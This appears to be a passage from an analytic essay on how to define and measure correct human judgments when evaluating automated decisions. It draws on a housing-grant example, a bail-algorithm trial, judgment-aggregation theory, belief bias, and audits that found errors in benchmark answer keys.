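Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this argument for tests of whether AI is human-like in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They took 30 questions, each with one official answer, from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and social support. They then asked 117 people to rate the possible answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, people's responses agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions and 45%, worse than guessing, for judging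 whether a remark was supportive.

These figures combine disagreement among participants with disagreement between participants and the benchmark. For example, the benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." as "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69.4 for supportiveness, and most ratings were above 50. A majority vote would have corrected this label, so the example is evidence for asking more people but not, by itself, for keeping the whole distribution of ratings. The participants were members of the public, and caseworkers or doctors might vary less.

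Ying and colleagues limit their claim to questions without an independent standard of correctness, such as whether an act is morally permissible. They accept that copying human errors may do harm in proving theorems or predicting protein structures. By that test, the grant needs both approaches. If two caseworkers disagree about where the applicant lives, at least one of them is wrong, but a disagreement about "reasonable effort" may only mean that they understand the phrase differently.

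A distribution of answers also doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or each find more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 60 of 100 caseworkers are sure that an applicant's effort was reasonable and 40 are sure that it was not. On another file, all 100 think either answer is defensible, but the form allows only one, and they split 60 to 40. Guerdan and colleagues, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), use "rating indeterminacy" for the second situation, in which one rater considers several answers reasonable, and recommend asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. Ying and colleagues dealt with a related problem by asking people separately how confident they were.

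The city could find out how much of the disagreement is noise by giving caseworkers some files a second time. If the two caseworkers who disagree on 12 of 100 files each change about 12 of their own decisions, random slips are enough to explain the difference between them. If each changes only 2, most of the disagreement is a stable difference in how they read the rule. In that case, averaging their decisions would make policy depend on who happened to be on the panel. It would be better to show the city the disagreement and let it decide what the rule means.

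Even if the city keeps the distribution of caseworkers' judgments, it still has to decide what to do with each applicant. Suppose 60% of caseworkers would grant a file. A system that recommended "grant" at random 60% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen caseworker on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of such files, while one that always recommended "grant" would agree on 60%. The random system would also treat identical applicants differently, which is what critics of noise object to. The distribution is more useful as a warning, shown next to the recommendation, that the caseworker's colleagues would be divided on the file.

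### What an ideal expert would decide

All these standards start from answers that real people give, so a mistake that everybody makes still counts as correct. A natural way to avoid this is to define H(x) as what a careful, fully informed expert would decide. A caseworker's decision then no longer counts if they overlooked the applicant's address, because they were not being careful.

To define the correct decision as the one a careful expert would make, we also need to define "careful." If a careful expert is by definition one who gets the answer right, then our definition of the correct decision is true but circular, and a tester cannot use it.

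The city could instead list the conditions for the expert's judgment: an hour for each file, no interruptions, full training and the rules at hand. But people can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong. Suppose caseworkers get 50 of 1,000 files wrong when they spend five minutes on each, and 10 wrong when they spend an hour. The list makes those 10 mistakes correct by definition. The city could add that the expert must not overlook an address or misread a date, but each addition rules out a mistake the city has already recognised in some other way. If it keeps adding conditions until no mistakes are left, the list again means "gets it right".

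Requiring the ideal expert to be "fully informed" causes a separate problem. Suppose two applicants have identical files, each showing one refused job offer. The first applicant refused because the job was three hours away, and the second gave no reason. An expert who knew everything might approve the first application and reject the second. No system that is given only the file could match both decisions, so every such system would be incorrect. If "fully informed" means only "has read the whole file", the requirement is fair because the system has the same information as the expert, but the expert may then be wrong about the applicant.

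Saul Kripke made a similar argument about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". Suppose the person has never added numbers as large as 57. Everything they have done also fits a different rule, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. One reply is that the person means addition because they are disposed to answer 125, not 5, when asked for 68 plus 57.

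Kripke had two main objections to this reply. A person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so if someone regularly forgets to carry, the reply implies that they mean some rule other than addition and follow it perfectly. Kripke thought idealising the person would not help. Nobody knows what someone with a much bigger brain would say, and stipulating that they would give the correct sum assumes that they mean addition, which is what the reply was supposed to explain.

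The objection about finite dispositions has limited force for the housing grant, because a caseworker can read any one file in minutes. It matters more for a medical record too long for any doctor to read. The objection about mistakes applies in full, because a caseworker can overlook an address.

One reply to Kripke, in Jerry Fodor's *A Theory of Content* (1990), is that science relies on idealisation all the time. Physicists use the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if ideal gases existed. Another, in John Heil and C. B. Martin's *Rules and Powers* (1998), is that something can have a disposition that never shows because something else interferes, so a person may be disposed to add correctly even when tiredness produces a wrong sum. Both replies make the idea of an ideal judge easier to defend, but neither lets the city tell which of a caseworker's habits are real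 competence and which are interference unless it already knows which decisions are right.

Philip Pettit's *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990) describes something closer to a procedure. When people disagree with one another, or with their own earlier judgments, they look for something that explains the difference, such as bad light or a missed fact. Over time they learn which circumstances to discount, and the favourable conditions are those that remain. Nobody has to list the conditions or know the right answers in advance. The city could likewise investigate each disagreement and discard decisions that the caseworkers themselves would withdraw. This procedure can't find a mistake that every caseworker makes consistently, because no disagreement would prompt an investigation. Two careful caseworkers may also still disagree after an investigation, in which case there may be no correct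 answer for that file.

Whether human reactions can define correctness also depends on the concept being judged. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts that involve how suitable people respond in suitable conditions. Colour is the usual example. On this account, something is red if it would look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), requires the suitable conditions to be described substantially, not just as "whatever it takes to get the answer right". He also distinguishes cases where the best opinion determines the truth from cases where it only tracks a truth that is already there.

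Wright's distinction divides the grant's conditions into two groups. Where the applicant lives does not depend on what anyone thinks, so even an ideal caseworker's opinion is only evidence about it. "Reasonable effort" is a better candidate for a response-dependent concept because it may have no standard beyond human judgment. But although we can describe daylight and normal sight without mentioning the colour of anything, it is much harder to describe a competent judge of effort without mentioning which efforts are reasonable.

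### When an outcome can overrule a human decision

When a human decision rests on a prediction, later events can be evidence that the human was wrong, but a single outcome is usually weak evidence. If 100 arrested people each have a 10% chance of committing a new crime before trial, releasing all of them may be the best policy even though about 10 will commit one. Over many cases, outcomes can show that one decision-maker predicts better than another.

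A decision often determines which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 people and detains the other 30. The court learns how many of the 70 commit new crimes, but not what the 30 would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is particularly serious when comparing the judge with an algorithm, because if the algorithm would have released some of the 30, nobody knows whether that would have been right.

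*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

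Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, and an earlier version of their paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), gives the full counts. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the judge's decision differed from it in 284, or 30%. The PSA's recommendation was harsher in 195 of these, and the judge's decision was harsher in 89. In the 948 cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the two differed in 232, or 24%.

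The researchers judged each bail decision by whether the defendant would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one. The court can count the false negatives but not the false positives, because it can't observe what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem.

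Randomisation allows a comparison of false positives without counting them. The two groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, a correct decision that the court can observe, or cash bail, a false positive that the court cannot observe. If the share of correct releases is one percentage point higher in one group, the share of false positives must be one point lower.

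*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk about the trial (Imai, 2025), gives outcome counts that illustrate the calculation, although they include slightly more new crimes than the published analysis. Without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 494 people who committed no new crime and 211 who did. With it, the numbers were 503 and 202. Correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1% of cases, so false positives fell by an estimated 0.7 points. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The total improvement is under two points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The published analysis likewise found no statistically significant effect on the judge's errors.

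No group in the trial had the PSA decide alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for that comparison. In the group without recommendations, the judge gave cash bail to 89 people to whom the PSA would have given a signature bond, and the researchers could not observe what those people would have done on a signature bond. Suppose none of the 89 would have committed a new crime, which is the best case for the PSA. The PSA would still have produced more false positives than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 people whom only the judge released committed no new crime. The researchers narrowed the range further by combining both halves of the trial. They concluded that the PSA alone would impose substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, and found no clear difference in false negatives overall. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024,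 and it too was harsher than the judge.

This definition of a right decision depends only on what would happen after a signature bond. As Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge, the right decision may also depend on what would happen after cash bail. Some people pay the bail and go free. If such a person would commit a new crime under either decision, cash bail counts as correct under this definition even though it did not prevent a new crime.

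The comparison also depends on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, a ratio the researchers call ℓ. For new crimes, the data clearly favour the judge over the PSA only if ℓ is at least 1.78, which means treating unnecessary cash bail as almost twice as bad as a release followed by a crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the result is ambiguous. The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. The data did not clearly favour the PSA for any value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100. Outcomes cannot determine which value of ℓ is right, so people still have to decide how to weigh the errors, even where later events can correct a judge's predictions.

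## Why human evaluations of complex logical decisions are imprecise

A standard based on one expert, a panel or an estimate of a hidden answer starts with people deciding individual cases. When a decision depends on many conditions joined by logic, people can often get it wrong even if they judge each condition well.

### Errors across ten conditions

Suppose a reviewer judges each of the ten housing-grant conditions correctly 95% of the time, and errors on different conditions are independent. If an applicant meets all ten, the reviewer grants the application only if all ten judgments are correct. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the reviewer wrongly refuses about 40% of qualified applicants. Two such reviewers working independently would both grant 36% of these applications and both refuse 16%, so they would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they each tossed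 a coin.

Now suppose the applicant fails exactly one condition. To grant the application, the reviewer has to miss that failure and judge the other nine conditions correctly. The chance of doing both is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%.

The difference arises because the rule joins its conditions with "and". When all ten conditions hold, a mistake on any of them turns a grant into a refusal. When exactly one fails, the reviewer grants the application only by misjudging that condition and judging the other nine correctly. A rule with "or" would reverse the pattern. If meeting any one of the ten conditions were enough, the reviewer would wrongly grant 40% of the applications that met none and wrongly refuse only 3% of those that met exactly one.

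A reviewer's grants are more reliable than the same reviewer's refusals. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 500 qualify and 500 fail one condition. The reviewer grants 299 applications correctly and 16 wrongly, and refuses 484 correctly and 201 wrongly, so 95% of the grants are correct but only 71% of the refusals are. Reviewers also look more consistent when a larger share of applications fail one condition, because two reviewers agree on 94% of those applications but on only 52% of the ones that qualify.

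Assuming 95% accuracy on every condition is a simplification, since few people misread whether someone rents their home. But a reviewer who is right 99% of the time on the seven plain conditions and 85% of the time on the three that need judgment would grant 57% of deserving applications, about the same as before. To grant 95% of them, a reviewer would need to be right 99.5% of the time on every condition.

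The assumption that a reviewer's mistakes are independent matters more. With 95% accuracy on each of the ten conditions, a reviewer could correctly grant anywhere from 50% to 95% of deserving applications, depending on how the mistakes fall across files. The share is 50% if no two mistakes fall on the same file, because the ten 5% error rates then add up. It is 95% if the reviewer misjudges everything on one file in twenty, perhaps from exhaustion, and nothing on the rest. Independent mistakes give 60%, near the bottom of the range. The 52% agreement between two reviewers also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If they made identical mistakes, they would agree on every file and still refuse 40% of the applicants who qualify.

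### Votes that contradict each other

A city that uses a panel to try to remove these mistakes has to decide what the panel votes on. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it.

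| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even when each judge on a three-judge court reasons well, the court's decision can depend on how it votes. The defendant can win two to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but lose if they vote on each condition for liability and then apply the law to those results. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. If H(x) stands for a panel's decision, it has no definite value in such a case until somebody chooses the voting procedure.

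List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two basic propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts either each proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed, meaning that the person accepts whatever follows from them. No procedure can turn such judgments into group judgments that are always complete, consistent and deductively closed while also meeting three conditions:

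- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the people swap places.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the individual judgments on that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

Among the three judges in the table, "valid contract", "breach" and "not both" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both", since it has rejected "not both". But "both" implies that there was a valid contract, which the group has also rejected.

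Groups can avoid this result by giving up one of its requirements. One senior reviewer could settle the conflicts, which violates anonymity. The panel could instead accept only propositions with very high support. List and Pettit give a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k for k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one. For ten conditions and a verdict, the threshold is more than 10/11, so three reviewers would have to be unanimous and would leave many files undecided. The panel could also vote on the conditions and derive the verdict from them, which violates systematicity because nobody votes on the verdict.

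If reviewers differ only in strictness, the more lenient ones accept every condition that a stricter one accepts. With an odd number of reviewers, the middle one is then in the majority on every vote, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that reviewer's own. The paradox arises only when reviewers are strict about different things or make unrelated mistakes.

### Voting on conditions or on the verdict

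The ten-condition example assumes that errors are independent. Suppose three of its reviewers sit on a panel and the applicant meets all ten conditions. Each reviewer would grant with probability 0.599, so a majority votes for the grant with probability 0.599² × (3 − 2 × 0.599), or about 65%, which is barely better than one reviewer alone. If the panel votes on each condition instead, the majority gets any one condition right with probability 0.95² × (3 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.993, and all ten with probability 0.993¹⁰, or about 93%.

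| Procedure | Grants when all ten conditions hold | Grants when exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 3.2% |
| Three reviewers voting on the verdict | 65% | 0.3% |
| Three reviewers voting on each condition | 93% | 0.7% |

Whenever two reviewers accept all ten conditions, each condition has a majority, so the panel that votes by condition grants every application that the other panel grants. The 28-point gap between 65% and 93% therefore consists of deserving applications on which the panel contradicts itself, because a majority accepts each condition but a majority also refuses the grant.

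Voting by condition can be worse than voting on the verdict. When one condition fails, it leads to more than twice as many wrongful grants, although both figures are small (see the last column). Both are much larger if reviewers are bad at judging one particular condition. For example, if the applicant caused their own hardship and each reviewer notices this only 40% of the time, voting by condition produces a wrongful grant 61% of the time, against 32% for voting on the verdict. Voting on the verdict does better only because reviewers' mistaken objections on other conditions happen to block some grants. If all three reviewers make the same mistakes, the two procedures give the same result, which is no better than a single reviewer's.

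The panel can also approve something that none of its members would approve. In another example from List and Pettit, employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, yet each condition has a two-to-one majority. The panel is right to overrule the three objections if they are mistakes, but it is wrong about all three conditions if each employee has noticed a real problem that the others missed.

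Voting by condition also requires people to agree on what the conditions are. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another person's conclusion. An experienced caseworker may be more certain that a family deserves help than of any finding about its "effort", and may judge that effort more generously as a result. A caseworker may also let a strong case on one condition make up for a weak case on another. The city's rule does not allow this, but a rule that did could not be split into ten separate votes.

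### Vague terms in a rule

So far each condition has had a right answer, which reviewers find 95% of the time, but "reasonable effort to find work" may not have one. Suppose three reviewers take it to mean at least three, five and eight job applications a month. For an applicant who sent six, two say yes and one says no, though none of them has misread the file. The vague term causes disagreement only about applicants who sent three to seven, so the amount of disagreement depends on how many applicants are in that range.

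Vagueness differs from ambiguity, where a phrase has several distinct meanings. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) lists several kinds of ambiguity, including references to an unclear period of time. For example, "at least five posts last month" might refer to the last calendar month or the last thirty days, and one more sentence in the rule would settle which. A number can also settle what "reasonable" means. If the rule requires "at least five applications", every reviewer will reach the same answer, but they will have to refuse a parent who sent four careful ones.

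Even mathematicians use vague standards when they decide whether a proof is good enough. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces instructions for a language model that looks for errors in proofs, and the wording would suit a human referee. The instructions tell the model to overlook "routine verifications" and "minor slips", and to allow background facts that an expert referee would grant without a citation. Two careful graders could disagree about what is routine, and they would have to use their own judgment to decide what an expert referee would grant. The instructions also state that several such gaps do not add up to an error, though a stricter grader might reasonably think that ten of them do.

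*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared human experts with seven language models as graders of university-level proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the solutions. The models were much more lenient than the experts in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, and some of that leniency was error. On problems that involve contour integrals, a standard technique in advanced calculus, some of the models gave clearly lower scores than the experts. The paper attributes this to experts accepting a familiar step without a written derivation, while the models penalised its absence. This disagreement is partly about how much a proof has to spell out.

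### Judging an argument by its conclusion

A reviewer who checks a system's explanation has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given. People tend to accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments that measured this effect in students.

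In the first experiment, 24 students each read four short passages on subjects such as smoking and police dogs. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to say whether a stated conclusion followed, assuming that everything in the passage was true. Only half of the conclusions followed, and only half were believable, according to ratings by a separate group. For example, suppose that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. But the conclusion is obviously true in real life, and 92% of the students accepted conclusions of this kind.

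| Share who accepted the conclusion | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In every experiment, the students accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones overall, but validity made much more difference when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the first experiment, it made no difference to how often they accepted believable conclusions.

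*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues) discusses one explanation, selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. Evans and colleagues also considered that people may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises about cigarettes do not contradict the conclusion, so a student may rely on what they already know. The students' spoken explanations fit a conflict between logic and belief. When a conclusion was valid but unbelievable, students who accepted it mentioned the premises more often, and those who rejected it brought in more irrelevant information.

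The participants were untrained students working on artificial problems. An experienced caseworker or doctor may do better, but even a smaller effect would make a reviewer's approval weak evidence that an explanation is valid. If a reader judged 50 valid and 50 invalid arguments at the acceptance rates from the second experiment, and all the conclusions were believable, they would accept 43 valid arguments and 33 invalid ones, so 43% of the accepted arguments would be invalid. If all the conclusions were unbelievable, only 17% would be. A caseworker would check an explanation less strictly when it supports refusing someone they already distrust, and training a system on human approval could reward it for such explanations.

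### Differences between experts

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that organisations measure noise with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently. In one such audit, insurance underwriters' premiums typically differed by 55%. Premiums are numbers, so the size of the difference is easy to see, but graders of logical work can disagree about the result, the reasoning, or both.

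*IMProofBench* (2025) contains something close to a noise audit for mathematical proofs. Several people independently graded AI-written answers to 43 research-level questions, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic and 68.9% on whether it showed mathematical insight. Their overall grades, on a scale from 0 to 3, matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%.

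Chance alone could produce 66.7% agreement on a yes-or-no question. Two graders who each marked 80% of answers "incorrect logic" at random would agree 68% of the time. According to the paper, this should be less of a problem in the benchmark's real grading, because the main grader of each question is more expert in its subject than the people who took part in this check. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody equally expert is available to check the main grader.

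Peer review is noisier, and its standard is vaguer. *PRAIB* (2026) reports that, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between human reviewers' scores was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS, two large AI research conferences. GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.36 for ICLR and 0.26 for NeurIPS. Reviewers weigh importance and novelty as well as correctness, so these figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes in logic and how much from differences in taste.

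### Seeing the system's answer first

A reviewer who has already seen the system's recommendation may decide differently than they would have alone. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 24% of cases after seeing it, compared with 30% without seeing it, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which managers gave algorithmic advice a weight of 25 to 30% in their final decisions. That is enough to change a verdict. Suppose a caseworker's own estimate of the chance that an applicant qualifies is 40%, and the system's is 90%. If the caseworker gives the system a weight of 30%, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55%, which changes the decision from refusal to approval.

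Showing people the system's recommendation before they decide also distorts the comparison between their judgment and the system's. Suppose caseworkers working alone agree with the system on 70 of 100 files. If they see its recommendation first and adopt it on a third of the other 30, they agree on 80. The system looks better although its recommendations are the same. Any definition of correctness that compares the system's output f(x) with the human judgment H(x) therefore needs an H(x) that does not depend on f(x).

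*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) describes an attempt to check for this problem. Its human judges marked AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them a summary of each proof by o4-mini, a language model. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, found no significant difference, and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

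The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A result that is not significant does not rule out a modest effect, and the proofs and the judges' experience may have changed along with the summaries. Agreement with o4-mini should have risen if the summaries helped judges notice errors it had found, or if judges were deferring to it. Flat agreement is hard to reconcile with a large gain in accuracy unless judges also caught more of o4-mini's mistakes. The researchers themselves withheld the summaries in experiments where a language model selected the proofs to be graded.

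*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs. They received each proof together with the judge's analysis of the error, and they confirmed 26 errors and overturned three. In those three, the judge had compared the proof with a more extensive one by Heath and wrongly marked a case as missing when the statement did not require it. The two experts therefore did not simply defer to the judge, but because they read its analysis first, the 26 confirmations do not show how many of the errors they would have found by themselves.

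The authors also read 18 proofs drawn at random from 371 in one of the classes that the AI judge had considered correct. If one in twenty of the 371 proofs contained an error, there would still be about a 40% chance that none of the 18 did.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

When an applicant fails exactly one of the ten conditions, a single reviewer correctly refuses about 97% of the time but judges all ten conditions correctly only 60% of the time. On 37% of these files, the refusal is right but at least one finding is wrong. Usually the reviewer identifies the failed condition but also marks a satisfied one as failed. The 37% also includes nearly 2% of files on which the reviewer misses the failed condition and refuses for some other, mistaken reason.

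This reviewer scores 97% on a test that counts only verdicts, but mistakes in the reasons can still affect the applicant. Someone who fails only the job-search condition, but is told the problem is their home, will try to fix the wrong thing. If they fix the real problem and reapply, they will meet all ten conditions, and the same reviewer's chance of deciding correctly will drop from 97% to 60%. This happens even though the reviewer is no worse than before, because the earlier verdicts were right despite the mistakes.

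Under this rule, one mistaken finding is enough to prevent a correct grant, so no correct grant can rest on mistakes like these. Testers therefore have a reason to include many deserving applications, because wrong reasoning about them leads to a wrong verdict.

The other option is to score each finding separately. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) does this for 110 questions about the European Union's AI Act. Experts wrote up to five criteria for the answer to each question. The "loose" score is the share of all criteria met, and the "strict" score is the share of questions whose answers meet every criterion. The strict score can be much lower because an answer that misses one criterion fails entirely. If every question has five criteria and a system meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it scores 95% on the loose measure and about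 77% on the strict one.

Scoring the reasoning is harder than scoring the verdict, as the graders in *IMProofBench* found. People can agree that a proof fails and still disagree about where. *GTBench* (2026) sorted errors in answers to graph-theory problems into types. On one topic, human experts mostly found invented facts, while an AI judge mostly found wrong algorithms in the same answers. On another, the AI judge mostly found incomplete reasoning, while the experts mostly found a different type of error. Reasons are still worth recording, but they need their own reference standard, and qualified people will agree on them less than on verdicts.

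### Errors in expert-made answer keys

Audits in 2026 found that the reference standards of two well-known AI benchmarks were not close to perfect, even though the experts who set them had time, several colleagues to check their work and problems with definite answers.

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check automatically. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors that needed correcting in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released the corrected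 benchmark on 12 June. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI audited the whole benchmark, so the 42% does not depend on how it picked a sample, but the figure includes only the errors that somebody found. The earlier figure of 1 in 20 came from a smaller version of the benchmark, and reviewers may have defined errors differently. The second reviewers probably missed a lot of errors, though the two figures do not show that they missed seven out of eight. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", and adds that models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed similar.

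Expert readers can easily correct small errors without noticing that they have done so. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* includes an exchange about the first example problem that Epoch AI made public. A reader pointed out that the problem made no sense as stated, which apparently nobody had reported before. The problem's author confirmed that one formula was nonsense. Other mathematicians had presumably read the formula as the author intended it.

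OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model must fix a reported fault in real software, and a set of tests determines whether it has succeeded. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers had vetted the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% still had errors.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not part of the task. One task could be solved only by naming a new function "get_annotation",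 a name that did not appear in the description. In 18.8%, the tests covered work missing from the description, such as fixes for two other bugs. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 audited tasks, which were selected because a model often failed them. Faulty tests make models fail, so this selection will contain an unusually high share of them. Still, 82 of the 138 tasks were faulty, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is faulty, which is well above the earlier estimate. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

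The overly narrow tests reject correct solutions, just as strict matching with a doctor's choice among three equally good drugs rejects the other two. To notice this fault, a reviewer has to imagine correct solutions other than the one in front of them. A model's failed attempts supply such solutions, which may be one reason an audit of failures found so much that the first three reviewers had missed.

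Both audits are also evidence against treating human verdicts as correct by definition. If the right answer to a problem were whatever its expert reviewers had accepted, Epoch AI would have had nothing to correct.

### What reduces the errors

Telling people to be more logical does not seem to help much. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid but believable conclusions, compared with 66% in the second experiment. Removing irrelevant text is a little more promising. In the second experiment, a group of 16 students who saw only the two premises accepted 44% of these conclusions, compared with 63 to 75% in the groups that read the whole passage. With so few students in each group, the difference was not statistically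 significant.

A checklist breaks a decision into parts that a reviewer can judge one at a time. In preliminary tests for their questions on the AI Act, Virgolin and colleagues found that a language model's verdicts matched the human author's better when it checked an answer against a list of criteria than when it compared the answer with a reference answer. They give no figure for the improvement, and a language model used the checklist, not a human reviewer. The evidence on clearer instructions also comes from language models. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had people resolve ambiguities in 30 management scenarios before four language models gave advice on them. The quality of the advice improved, most of all in how well it respected the constraints of the scenario. Human reviewers might benefit as much, or they might benefit less because they can already guess what unclear instructions mean.

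Once the city has a record of each condition, it can focus extra checks where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose a second reviewer rechecks only the conditions that the first reviewer marked as failed, and the second reviewer's decision stands. A deserving applicant is then refused only if both reviewers make the same mistake on some condition, so the chance of a correct grant rises from 60% to 98%. This takes an average of half an extra judgment per deserving file, compared with 20 for a panel of three. However, it also leads to more wrongful grants. When exactly one condition fails, the chance of a wrongful grant rises from about 3% to 10%, because the application now passes that condition if either reviewer misses the failure. A city might accept this if it cares more about families losing their homes than about overpayments.

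The second reviewer must not know what the first one decided, because that knowledge would influence the recheck just as a system's recommendation would. For the same reason, a caseworker could write down a verdict before the recommendation appears. The emergency clinicians who complained that recommendations arrived too late had accidentally worked this way. Recording an independent verdict first takes the caseworker time on every file. It gives the city a value of H(x) that the system has not influenced, but it does not make the verdict more accurate.

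Software can check every logical step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language that researchers in mathematics increasingly use. The difficulty is then in stating the problem correctly, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement does not solve the intended problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems in Lean, of which AI translated 18 from ordinary mathematical language. Those translations passed Epoch AI's first review, but its staff say that they are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

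*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) takes a similar view of mathematical results produced by OpenAI's systems. It reports no confirmed serious error remaining in the main results, but notes that unresolved gaps may remain. It accepts the machine-checked proofs as proofs of the propositions as encoded, but states that people have not independently reconstructed every informal argument. It recommends building confidence through several sources, including formal checks, human reconstruction, reuse by other mathematicians and public correction, and keeping the reviewers' own judgments open to revision.

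For the housing grant, software can read seven of the ten yes/no findings straight from the file and easily combine all ten without error. If reviewers judge only the remaining three conditions, each with 95% accuracy, they grant 86% of deserving applications instead of 60%, mostly because they have fewer questions to answer.

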